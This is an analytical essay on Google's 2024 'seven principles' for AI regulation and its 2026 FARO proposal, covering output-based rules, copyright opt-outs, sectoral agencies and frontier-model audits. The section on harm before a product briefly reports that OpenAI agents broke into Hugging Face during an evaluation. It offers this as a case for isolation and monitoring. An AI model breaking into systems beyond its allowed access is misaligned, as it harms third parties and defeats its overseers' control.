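# Google's "7 principles for getting AI regulation right"

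## What did Google propose in June 2024, and why then?

Kent Walker's *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (2024) is a post of about a thousand words that appeared on Google's company blog on 26 June 2024. Walker is president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, where he oversees legal matters, government relations and content policy. He endorsed five bills then before the US Congress and listed seven principles for lawmakers writing AI rules. The post contains no definitions, penalties or statutory text.

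Walker wrote for legislators, mainly federal ones. He began with the state lawmakers "from Connecticut to California" who were proposing legal frameworks for AI, and asked what regulating it well would mean in practice. He then turned to the federal government, whose approach he thought was working.

### The setting

Walker pointed to several federal efforts. AI companies, including Google, had made voluntary commitments about how they would develop AI. President Biden had issued an executive order in 2023 that gave federal agencies guidance on AI. The House of Representatives had formed a bipartisan committee to consider legislation. On 15 May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, led by then majority leader Chuck Schumer, had published a policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

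The roadmap matters most here because the five bills come from it. The senators wrote it after nine forums with more than 150 experts. Walker and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, both attended the first forum in September 2023. The roadmap's main request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few explicit guardrails in the document, and Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, read it as a decision to spend now and regulate later.

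That reading is fair to the roadmap's emphasis, though the senators also raised stricter options. They encouraged Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing a model before release, and to review whether to ban some uses of AI. They also noted a dispute over how to decide which systems a law covers. One proposal was a compute threshold, which would cover any model trained with more than a set number of calculations (10^26 floating-point operations, for example). Another was to classify systems by use. The senators leaned towards a third option, which was to regulate systems based on their capabilities. But they attached no bill to any of these options, so an endorsement of the roadmap's bills did not include them.

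The states were moving faster than Congress. Walker counted more than 600 state AI bills, which may have been low, since Wagner, in *California's Effort to Regulate AI Would Stifle Innovation*, put the number at 745 for the first half of 2024, ten times the total for all of 2023. Colorado had enacted a broad AI law in May, and California's senate had passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the developers of the largest models. Google also created its US Federal Affairs team in 2024, according to PPC Land. Walker did not explain his timing, but the circumstances suggest that he acted then because Congress had just produced a programme Google liked while the states were producing laws it might not like.

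### The five bills

The senators named exactly five bills by title.

- The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) would authorise the National AI Research Resource, a shared national resource for AI researchers. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2024 but Congress did not pass it. Senators have since reintroduced it, and an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) was still urging its passage in July 2026.
- The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) would give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes technical standards but does not enforce rules. The bill cleared committee in 2024 and then missed the annual defence bill, to which its supporters had hoped to attach it. Its sponsors revived it in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).
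- The AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) would award prizes for AI research. It had not passed by September 2024, when Axios (2024) listed it among seven bills that the lobbying group TechNet wanted Congress to approve.
- The Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330) would make clear that small firms may spend loans from a federal programme on business software and cloud computing. Its later history is harder to trace.
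- The Workforce DATA Act (S. 2138) would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics record how many jobs automation displaces and creates, and which skills employers want. Its own fate is also obscure, but the idea survived. In May 2026 Google endorsed the Workforce Transparency Act, which would collect data on AI use that companies volunteer, as Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported.

None of the five bills would restrict AI developers. They would not require a licence to train a model or a test before its release, and they would not make anyone liable for harm. The Safety Institute bill comes closest to oversight, but its standards are voluntary, according to a summary from Senator Todd Young's office quoted by Giant FM. The other bills would fund research, expand what a loan can be used for, or gather statistics.

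At about the same time, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit research group, published a scorecard for judging AI legislation. As PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* described the scorecard, a strong law would limit the data companies collect, require impact assessments, ban some uses and let individuals sue. The five bills are less restrictive and include none of these provisions.

There is nothing disreputable about backing these bills, which had sponsors from both parties. OpenAI also supported two of them. Google had a small commercial interest in the loan bill because it sells cloud computing. But the bills regulate almost nothing, even though Walker introduced them with the opening line "AI is too important not to regulate". Any regulation Google wanted has to be found in the principles.

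### The seven principles

Walker gave them in this order:

1. Support responsible innovation. Governments should spend on AI research and on safeguards together, because each helps the other.
2. Focus on outputs. Rules should apply to what an AI system produces or does, and not to how engineers design or train it. This is output-based regulation.
3. Strike a sound copyright balance. Developers should be able to learn from public material under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent, and under similar rules such as the text-and-data-mining exceptions in EU law, which permit copying for computer analysis. Website owners should have a machine-readable opt-out, a signal on the site that tells companies not to train AI on its content.
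4. Plug gaps in existing laws. An act that is illegal without AI is illegal with it. Lawmakers should add new rules only where the old ones fail to reach.
5. Empower existing agencies. Sectoral regulators, the agencies responsible for single fields such as banking or medicines, should handle AI in their own fields. Walker saw no more need for one all-purpose AI law than for a "Department of Engines".
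6. Adopt a hub-and-spoke model. One expert agency (the hub), such as NIST, should advise the sectoral regulators (the spokes).
7. Strive for alignment. Rules should be national, should follow international standards where possible, and should step in where harm occurs without inhibiting research in general. Walker did not mention preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, but "truly national approaches" points that way.

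The seven principles do not distinguish frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from other AI systems, such as spam filters. Google drew that distinction only later, in a June 2026 white paper.

### "Support responsible innovation"

The first principle is also the vaguest. Walker defends it by arguing that innovation and safeguards complement each other, since technical advances "actually increase safety" by making systems more resilient.

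This is easy to accept as a claim about budgets, because Congress can fund both, and the senators asked for research money and NIST testing facilities in the same chapter. Some progress in AI is also progress in safety. Walker's examples include flood forecasts that cover 460 million people in 80 countries up to seven days ahead. He also hoped AI would reverse the "defender's dilemma" in computer security, where a defender must stop every attack but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

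But attackers can use the same advances. A year earlier, in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (2023), Walker had warned that AI-generated exploits might make cyberattacks more sophisticated. The senators made a similar point about biological weapons. Whether progress makes people safer on balance therefore depends on which capabilities arrive and who gets to use them first. The 2024 post gives examples only of progress making people safer. By June 2026, Google was writing that recent advances in cybersecurity and biology had shown the need for safeguards on the most advanced models, which is a somewhat different claim from saying that advances themselves bring safety.

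The harmony also ends when a company has to decide whether to release a particular model. Suppose a developer has finished a model but needs two more months to test it for misuse. More money for research and safeguards will not settle whether to wait. Walker favoured good practices that build trust and "don't slow beneficial innovation". Taken strictly, this would rule out the two months of testing unless somebody already knew that the model was not beneficial, which is what the test is meant to find out. The senators were more willing to accept delay, and urged companies not to release systems that cannot meet industry standards.

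Walker's second argument concerns a "global technology race". He wrote that the winners will be the countries that deploy AI best across all sectors, not the one that invents something first. He compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, whose value depended on wide use. This is a reasonable case for training workers and helping small firms, and it fits the five bills well, but it is a much weaker case against rules for developers. If invention does not decide the race, a rule that delays a handful of frontier models by a few months harms a country less than it would in a race to be first. Regulation might even help, because people adopt what they trust. Walker had written in 2023 that without trust, businesses and consumers would hesitate to use AI. He also did not hold to the argument consistently. In a later essay, *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity* (2024), he asked for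 the urgency of the 1960s space race, which was a race to be first.

Walker also cited a McKinsey estimate that AI's global economic impact would be worth $17 trillion to $25 trillion a year by 2030, an amount comparable to US GDP. His later essay gives the source as a McKinsey report of June 2023, and the total matches. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* puts the annual value of generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, at $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion, and that of other AI and analytics at $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion. The sum is $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion, the range O'Sullivan (2023) reported at the time in *AI's Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts*.

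McKinsey's sum is an estimate of the value AI could unlock if organisations used it across the economy, which McKinsey expected to take time. In its scenarios, half of today's work activities become automated at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, so 2030 is too early to expect the full benefit. Roughly two-thirds of the total comes from older kinds of AI and analytics, not from the generative models that had set off the rush to legislate. McKinsey's productivity forecast is also far more cautious than the headline number. It estimated that generative AI might add between 0.1 and 0.6 percent a year to labour productivity growth through 2040, depending on how fast firms adopt it and what the affected workers do next.

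Even if the figure were exactly right, a legislator could not use it to work out how much of the value a given rule would cost. McKinsey listed regulation, along with investment and deployment, among the decisions that will affect the pace of adoption, but that does not show that a testing requirement would forfeit any particular sum. The figure does show that the stakes are high for both careless regulation and careless deployment.

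The principle "support responsible innovation" would certainly rule out a general halt to AI development, which Walker had dismissed in 2023 as unlikely to work. It would probably also rule out safeguards that cause delay and have no plausible benefit, but few people propose those. Beyond these cases, it is hard to find a bill that the principle would exclude. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted a dedicated regulator and compulsory outside audits of large training runs, yet its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024) endorsed the principle without reservation. The principle therefore does not decide much between the group's position and Google's.

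### What was new

Much of the list repeated earlier Google positions. *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an earlier, undated Google policy paper, quotes Pichai's slogan that AI is too important not to regulate. Its twelve recommendations begin with a sectoral approach built on existing regulation. The paper rejects "one size fits all" rules, says regulators need not start from scratch, and asks for standards that work across borders. These points cover most of the principles on existing laws, existing agencies and alignment. Walker's May 2023 agenda added opportunity, global competition and a call for "proportional, risk-based regulation". The hub-and-spoke model followed in June 2023, when Google suggested that NIST should guide other agencies.

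The endorsement of named bills was new, and it tied general advice to particular votes in Congress. The copyright principle was also new, appearing neither among the twelve recommendations nor in Walker's 2023 post. The emphasis on outputs was a narrower version of an older idea. The earlier paper had recommended that regulators look at "specific applications of AI — not the science of AI itself", which covers more than outputs. A regulator who looks at a hiring tool as an application can ask how an employer means to use it before anyone has applied for a job, while one who looks only at outputs has to wait until the tool has produced some.

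The seven principles in the 2024 list also don't mention risk assessments before launch. In the earlier paper, Google had accepted that it was reasonable to expect a documented assessment before any launch, with deeper analysis for riskier products. It wanted the organisation using the AI to do this work, not the supplier of a general-purpose system, arguing that only the user knows the context. Regulators could then ask to see the results. The duty was modest and fell mostly on Google's customers, but it applied before any harm had occurred.

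## Should the law govern what AI produces, or how it is built and trained?

A legislature that followed principles two (outputs), three (copyright) and four (gaps in existing laws) would leave AI development and training largely unregulated, and would act when a result caused harm, mostly under existing laws.

### The argument for outputs

Much of the argument for regulating what AI produces is sound. Machine learning methods change faster than statutes. If Congress required developers to check their training data with a particular test for bias, engineers who later found a better method, such as correcting the finished model, would still have to run the old test. The people affected also care about results. An applicant wrongly refused a loan is no better off if the bank used a spreadsheet instead of a neural network.

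Walker also worried that rules on technique would restrict useful work along with harmful work, since the same training methods produce models that help chemists and models that help fraudsters. He still held this view two years later, when he discussed Google's newer proposals on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He said that society should agree on the goals and then leave innovators to find ways of meeting them.

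### A lender whose model discriminates

Suppose a US bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a personal loan. The model has no data on race, but it uses postcodes, job histories and spending patterns. It approves 600 of every 1,000 white applicants and 420 of every 1,000 Black applicants.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 already bans racial discrimination in lending, and it covers decisions made with AI even though it doesn't mention AI. A rejected applicant could try to prove *disparate treatment*, meaning that the bank treated her worse because of her race. That would be hard here, since nobody at the bank intended the result and the model was never given her race.

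The more promising claim is *disparate impact*, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. The proof has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that the model hits one group much harder. Here Black applicants get approval at 70 percent of the white rate.
2. The bank shows that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory model would have met that need about as well. Perhaps a version without postcodes would have approved 520 Black applicants with no more defaults.

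So far this is a success for Walker's fourth principle, because a law from 1974 covers a model from 2026. But the disparate-impact route is politically fragile. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop giving priority to such cases, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the effects test from its lending rule. Without that test, a bank that discriminates by accident would face little risk of liability under the Act.

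Evidence is another problem, because the applicant sees only her own refusal. For most loans other than mortgages, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, so the comparison between 600 and 420 may not exist until somebody estimates it. The third step also depends on facts about development. To show that a better model was available, the applicant needs to know what alternatives the bank or its software supplier tested, and if neither kept records, she will struggle to prove this.

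A duty to test alternatives and keep the results would fill that gap. The fourth principle, that lawmakers should fill gaps, seems to allow such a duty. The second principle, read strictly, counts against it, because the duty would govern how developers build the model. The sensible reading is that output-based regulation sometimes cannot work without a few rules about development.

### When harm comes before the product

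Lending suits Google's argument because the harm comes from a decision about an identifiable person, and a court can order compensation. Other harms can occur before a company sells a product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being evaluated. The independent evaluator METR described the break-in in a report that August.

One could call a break-in by an AI system an output. Laws against hacking already exist, and the prospect of paying damages gives a developer some reason to be careful. But these laws apply only after a break-in, and many require proof of what a person intended. The precautions that might prevent one, such as isolating the agents, monitoring them and limiting what they can access, all concern how a company develops and tests its models. A legislature that waited for a harmful product before regulating would be too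 late to require those precautions.

Walker's 2024 list called for "intervention at points of actual harm", which leaves little room for precautions of this kind. But by June 2026, Google wanted developers of frontier models to secure unreleased models against theft and prepare for serious incidents, under a new regulatory organisation it called FARO. This is a large but justified exception to the rule about outputs.

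### Why Google accepts a compute threshold it dislikes

If some models need special rules, the law must identify them. A compute threshold is one way to do it. For a standard language model, a common approximation of the number of calculations is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of words it learns from). A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26 floating-point operations.

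A developer can calculate how much computing a model will use before training starts, but that figure measures effort rather than danger. Google calls the test both too broad and too narrow. A huge model that predicts the weather could exceed the threshold while posing no particular threat, and a small model that is good at hacking could fall below it. The problem of missing dangerous small models is likely to get worse as developers learn to get more from less computing, and Walker told Frazier that smaller models were becoming increasingly capable.

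Google nonetheless accepts 10^26 operations as "an initial criterion". It wants NIST or FARO to promptly replace the number with a capability standard based on whether a model could meaningfully assist cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a capability standard requires agreed tests, and Walker conceded to Frazier that there was no consensus yet on what the standard should be. Such tests also require a trained model. A compute threshold is a poor measure of risk but a reasonable way to decide whose models deserve a closer look. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Walker praised in the 2024 post, used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. The weakness in Google's plan is that "promptly" sets no date, so the placeholder could last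 for years while models that deserve scrutiny fall below it.

A capability test also examines outputs only in a loose sense. Testers study what the model produces in a laboratory, before anyone has come to harm, to find out what it *could* do. If that counts as focusing on outputs, the principle is compatible with quite demanding regulation before release.

### The gaps Google would fill

For everyday AI, Google still prefers existing law. But its 2026 paper accepts several new federal duties, which the 2024 post had not named.

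Most of them protect children who use chatbots. Companies would have to take reasonable measures to display persistent disclaimers, filter out sexual or romantic content, stop a chatbot from claiming to be a person, and avoid encouraging emotional dependency. Google also proposes banning unpredictable rewards and game-like features that encourage unhealthy use. When a user raises suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause and show a page of crisis resources, in coordination with lifeline services.

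Google also wants a federal requirement for watermarks and provenance data in generative AI. A watermark is a signal hidden in an image, video or recording that software can detect. Provenance data is a cryptographically protected record of where a file came from and how people have altered it. Google opposes requiring a visible label on every AI-made item, because people might then trust anything unlabelled, and because seeing labels on trivial edits such as red-eye removal would lead them to ignore other labels.

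These concessions are real, and they show the limits of the slogan that whatever is illegal without AI is illegal with it. No law written before AI covers a machine that tells a teenager it is human, because only a machine can make that claim falsely. Several of the duties are also rules about design. A company has to build its system to watermark images as it generates them, and a ban on game-like rewards applies whether or not a child has been harmed.

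Google has an interest in the watermarking rule because it makes SynthID, one such watermark, and helped develop C2PA, a standard for provenance data. Rivals would have to adopt something Google already has. That is a reason to let a neutral body choose the standards, though not to reject the rule. On privacy, where new duties might cost Google more, the paper asks mainly for technical standards and incentives.

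### Harms that nobody can point to

Gondwe (2026), who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, made a more basic objection in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. He noted that Google reserves its new institution for dramatic dangers such as cyberattacks and leaves familiar ones mostly to existing law. He argued that most existing laws work only where there is a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. Many AI harms build up slowly and involve several companies, so no single decision clearly breaks the law.

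One of his examples is a local newsroom that loses visitors to its site, and then advertising income, because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting, though nobody has clearly copied an article. In another, managers use automated tools to rank applicants, assign shifts, monitor staff and recommend dismissals. Each decision may be small, but together they change who holds power, and the institution may depend on the technology by the time anyone sees the pattern.

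In the conversation with Frazier, Walker answered that existing bodies of law are foundations that legislators should update. A better reply would be that existing law isn't confined to single acts with obvious victims. Disparate-impact claims concern patterns that no individual applicant can see, and competition law deals with the slow effects of market power. A new AI statute would also face the difficulty that Gondwe describes, because Congress would still have to say which losses of readers count as an injury and who must pay for them.

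This reply rebuts the idea that existing law has nothing to offer, but it doesn't answer his point about timing and evidence. People can't challenge a pattern without records of it, or appeal a machine's decision if they don't know a machine made it. Lawmakers could add requirements to employment or lending law to keep records and hear appeals without creating an AI regulator, but those requirements would have to apply before anyone had proved harm.

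### How copyright law treats training

To train a model, a developer first downloads and stores copies of pages. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the text well. Copyright law can apply to those copies even if the finished model never reproduces a page.

In the United States, a developer who uses copyrighted work without permission normally relies on fair use. A court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative" (serves a new purpose or adds something new); the nature of the original work; how much of it the developer used; and the effect on the market for the original. The developer has to prove the defence, and nobody can be sure it applies until a court has ruled.

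A 2019 European Union directive includes copyright exceptions for text and data mining. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for scientific research. Companies may do the same for any purpose, unless the copyright owner has reserved the right, which for online material requires a machine-readable opt-out. This gives opt-outs legal force in Europe, but if training is fair use in the United States, they work there only when the developer chooses to respect them.

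Google's wording on training data hardened between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 Walker balanced fair use against an opt-out that website owners "should be able to" use. In its 2026 paper, Google calls training on public web data "legally protected" and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery. It says "responsible model developers" should offer the opt-out. Google also added measures for creators, including trial partnerships with websites and payments for specialised material that isn't public.

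The gallery comparison doesn't help much, because an art student doesn't usually copy every painting in the building, and the lawsuits are about copying. Google's deals may also weaken its case. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued in a court brief against OpenAI that a robust market in training licences already exists, so developers who don't pay are harming it. Google could answer that it pays for access to private material, not for permission to learn from public pages, but that distinction will be hard to maintain if more publishers put their work behind a login.

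### What Google-Extended covers

Google's opt-out for training is called Google-Extended. It works as follows:

1. The owner of a website edits its robots.txt file, a public text file with instructions for automated visitors.
2. The owner adds an entry that names Google-Extended and lists the parts of the site that are off limits.
3. Google's ordinary crawlers go on visiting the site. Google-Extended is not a separate crawler, as Google explains in its documentation, but an instruction about what Google may do with the pages it collects.
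4. Google leaves those pages out when it trains future models for its Gemini apps and for Vertex AI, its service for software developers. It also stops using them for "grounding" in these products, which means looking up web pages while composing an answer, as Google told the UK Parliament.

Blocking Google-Extended doesn't change a site's place in Google Search or in its AI features, because those features count as Search products. They include AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, which gives longer answers. According to search consultant Marie Haynes' guide, *should you use google extended in robots txt*, a publisher who wanted to keep text out of them had to use the controls for search previews, which also removed the text from ordinary results. Blocking Google-Extended also can't remove what existing models have already learned, according to the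 guide.

The opt-out, then, did not cover the AI product most likely to draw readers away from a newspaper. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites Pew Research Center research which found that people who saw an AI Overview clicked on an ordinary result 8 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when there was no overview. They clicked on the overview's own sources only 1 percent of the time. The study compares different searches, so it doesn't prove that the summaries caused the whole difference, but publishers have reason to worry.

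Competition regulators have done more about this than copyright law has. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features without losing their place in the ordinary results. Publishers can also refuse to let Google use their content for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Google must credit sources clearly, and has nine months to comply with the order. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would extend the controls worldwide.

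The European Commission opened an antitrust inquiry into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, according to the Chinese trade report *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (CBINEWS, 2026). The Commission then asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out, with answers due by 28 August 2026. In *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, Stanciuc (2026) thought the replies might decide whether the opt-out was enough.

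The British order is relevant to Gondwe's newsroom. The regulator addressed a gradual loss of readers without any AI statute, which supports Google's confidence in general law. But it did so by imposing rules in advance on one dominant company, without requiring any publisher to prove an infringement first.

Even a perfect opt-out would not resolve Gondwe's other complaint. Developers collect work by default, and creators have to find out and object. A large media company has lawyers and engineers to do this, but a freelance journalist or a small African publisher may not know that a developer has used their work. Freelancers often can't object at all, because whoever runs the website controls the opt-out. An opt-in would shift the burden to developers, but they would have to find and ask millions of owners, which the richest companies could best afford to do.

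### What the courts have decided

Google's 2026 paper extends its focus on outputs to copyright, arguing that the test should be whether a particular image or text copies an existing work, "regardless of how it was created". Creators would report infringing material and companies would remove it. That might work for a picture on a public website, but it is less useful when a chatbot reproduces a page in a private conversation that the author will never see.

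American courts have not adopted Google's test. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). The outcome depended on how Anthropic had obtained and kept the books, not on what its model produced. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The same month, another judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that both decisions were limited to the facts before the court. The authors suing Meta have sought permission to appeal.

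The first appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Ross's contractors used Westlaw's headnotes, short editorial summaries of points of law, to write training questions. On 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

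The case is awkward for Google because Ross's search engine showed users passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never showed them a headnote. Under a test of outputs alone, Ross should have won. It lost because it had copied the headnotes to build a substitute for the product they came from. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court's reply to the argument that headnotes were a convenient source: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

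The ruling doesn't settle the matter for Gemini or ChatGPT. Ross's system was not generative, as the court noted, and a general chatbot doesn't replace any single book as directly as Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. The larger test is the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The judge had not yet decided on fair use when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) surveyed the 56 outside briefs on 11 November. The US government supports OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two sides. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If the judge agrees, Google may face more legal risk from AI search than from training.

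Google also faces a lawsuit over the training of Gemini, filed in July 2026 by the novelist Scott Turow and publishers including Hachette and Elsevier. They allege that Google used books they had supplied for services such as Google Books, where readers could search the text and see short extracts. No court had ruled on the claims when Southern (2026) reported them in *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*. If the allegations are true, Google-Extended would not have helped these publishers, because a robots.txt file controls the use of web pages and they had given Google the books directly.

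## Who should oversee AI: existing agencies or a new body?

Walker's fifth and sixth principles leave enforcement to existing agencies. The aim is to "make every agency an AI agency", with a central hub such as NIST providing advice on AI. Only the agencies, which already understand fields such as banking, medicine or aviation, would be able to give orders.

### An AI tool that reads X-rays

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The program misses 3 of every 100 cases in the company's trial, but 12 of every 100 at a rural hospital with older scanners.

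NIST would supply methods but have no say in whether an AI program is good enough to sell. It already publishes a voluntary guide to finding and measuring the risks of AI systems, and it could add advice on testing whether an image-reading model still works on unfamiliar equipment.

That decision would belong to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The FDA would first determine whether the program is a medical device, which depends largely on what the company intends it for. It would then weigh the evidence that the program is safe and effective, and might ask for trials on older scanners or a warning on the label. Missing 12 cases in 100 may be tolerable if a radiologist reads every image, but may not be if the hospital uses the program to decide who can wait. NIST's computer scientists are not qualified to make that medical judgement.

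If the company hid the failures, the FDA, unlike NIST, could send a warning letter, order a recall, seek fines or ask the Justice Department to go to court.

This approach works less well when a patient uploads the same X-ray to a general chatbot. The developer doesn't sell the chatbot for diagnosis, so the FDA's authority is much less clear. The AI model behind it also drafts loan letters and writes computer code. Several regulators can claim authority over some of its uses, but none over the model itself. If the developer trained it carelessly, each agency may have to find the same defect separately.

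### Where the model came from

In June 2023, after the Commerce Department asked for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable, Google proposed spreading oversight across agencies, with NIST issuing technical guidance, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. It rejected a "Department of AI". Walker said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that he didn't expect "a single body that governs all AI" because the risks differ across banking, healthcare and transport.

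Some of Google's rivals disagreed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and withdraw the licence from developers who broke safety rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing agency the same month. Critics reasonably worried that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. But Altman's agency would have had authority over the general-purpose model itself, and Google's hub-and-spoke approach gave no agency that authority.

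### The condition of the hub

The hub-and-spoke model depends on a strong hub because agencies differ in technical expertise. The FDA has reviewed medical software for decades, and bank examiners are used to checking lenders' statistical models. Other agencies may have hardly anyone who could examine an AI system, so they would rely heavily on NIST.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has lost two directors in quick succession. Collin Burns left in under a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months and gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

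By November the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). It still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This doesn't prove that the centre's technical work is poor, but a hub that doesn't publish is less useful to the agencies it is supposed to advise, and they have less reason to trust its advice if they suspect the White House shapes it.

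Events in June 2026 exposed another weakness of existing agencies. They could evidently act against a frontier model, but they lacked a settled test for when to do so. The government used export controls, a tool for keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, against Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled two of them. OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies thought these moves excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

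### What Google proposed in June 2026

Google's white paper, published that same month, divides AI into two tracks. Everyday AI would stay mostly under existing laws and agencies, while a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, would oversee frontier models.

The FARO would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google also cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the power grid, and the American Medical Association. The last is an odd example, because doctors don't have to join the association and state medical boards license them.

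Google's plan would work roughly as follows:

1. A company that develops a frontier model becomes a member. A compute threshold would identify these companies until somebody devises a test of capabilities.
2. The company publishes its own safety framework. This sets out levels of risk and the precautions for each, security for unreleased models, a plan for serious incidents, and arrangements for internal oversight.
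3. Once a year, an outside audit firm carries out a "procedural" audit, which checks whether the company followed its framework. The auditor works from a standard set of documents. The company can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report becomes final, and the report then goes to the FARO in confidence.
4. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company attests to the FARO that it has followed its framework and tested the model appropriately. It also gives the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security.
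5. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, independent auditors could carry out "substantive" audits, which would examine the models against those standards.

The FARO's industry members would fund it, allowing it to offer market salaries to AI experts, some of whom could hold security clearances. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't specify the proportions. Google suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department could supervise the FARO, but doesn't choose among them.

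Google hopes other governments will sign reciprocity agreements to automatically accept models that the FARO has verified. In a July discussion with Walker, Frazier doubted that other countries would trust a scheme so rooted in the United States. Walker replied that it could draw on international standards bodies and start with the leading labs, most of which are American. This may persuade close allies, but foreign regulators who can't read the confidential audit reports would have to trust the FARO's account of them.

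The plan is also weaker at first than the comparison with FINRA suggests, because a procedural audit only checks whether a company kept its own promises. Suppose a lab's framework commits it to measuring how well each model can hack and to having a senior executive review the result. If a model scored alarmingly high and the lab released it after the executive's review, the lab could still pass its audit. Only a substantive audit would assess whether the release was safe, and Google gives no date for the first one.

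### Hassabis's version

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published his own plan on X on 14 July 2026. He too compared the organisation he proposed to FINRA, and wanted industry to fund it and the federal government to oversee it. But he put more weight on testing models. A board of independent technical experts would review them, and the organisation would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, but testing could later become mandatory.

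This plan would address the example above, since outside experts would see the lab's alarming score before the release. It also includes a fixed waiting period, which Walker's 2024 post seemed to discourage. But it depends on good tests, and there is no agreed standard for them yet. A bad test can reassure people about a dangerous model or delay a harmless one. For this reason, Google's procedural audits could start sooner, and the two plans would fit together well enough if they did.

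Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis, according to Claims Journal. Agreement among these rivals shows that the plan is practical for them, and it is also a reason to examine how much the plan would burden them.

### Did Google change its mind?

Walker told Frazier that the FARO would complement testing by classified government agencies and the national laboratories. Existing law would remain the foundation for everyday AI. He said Google was proposing the body now because the tools were growing more powerful and it was time to break the stalemate between heavy regulation and none.

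This is accurate for everyday AI, since the same regulators would still oversee a bank's lending model or a hospital's X-ray program. The FARO would be private and cover only a few companies, so it isn't a Department of AI.

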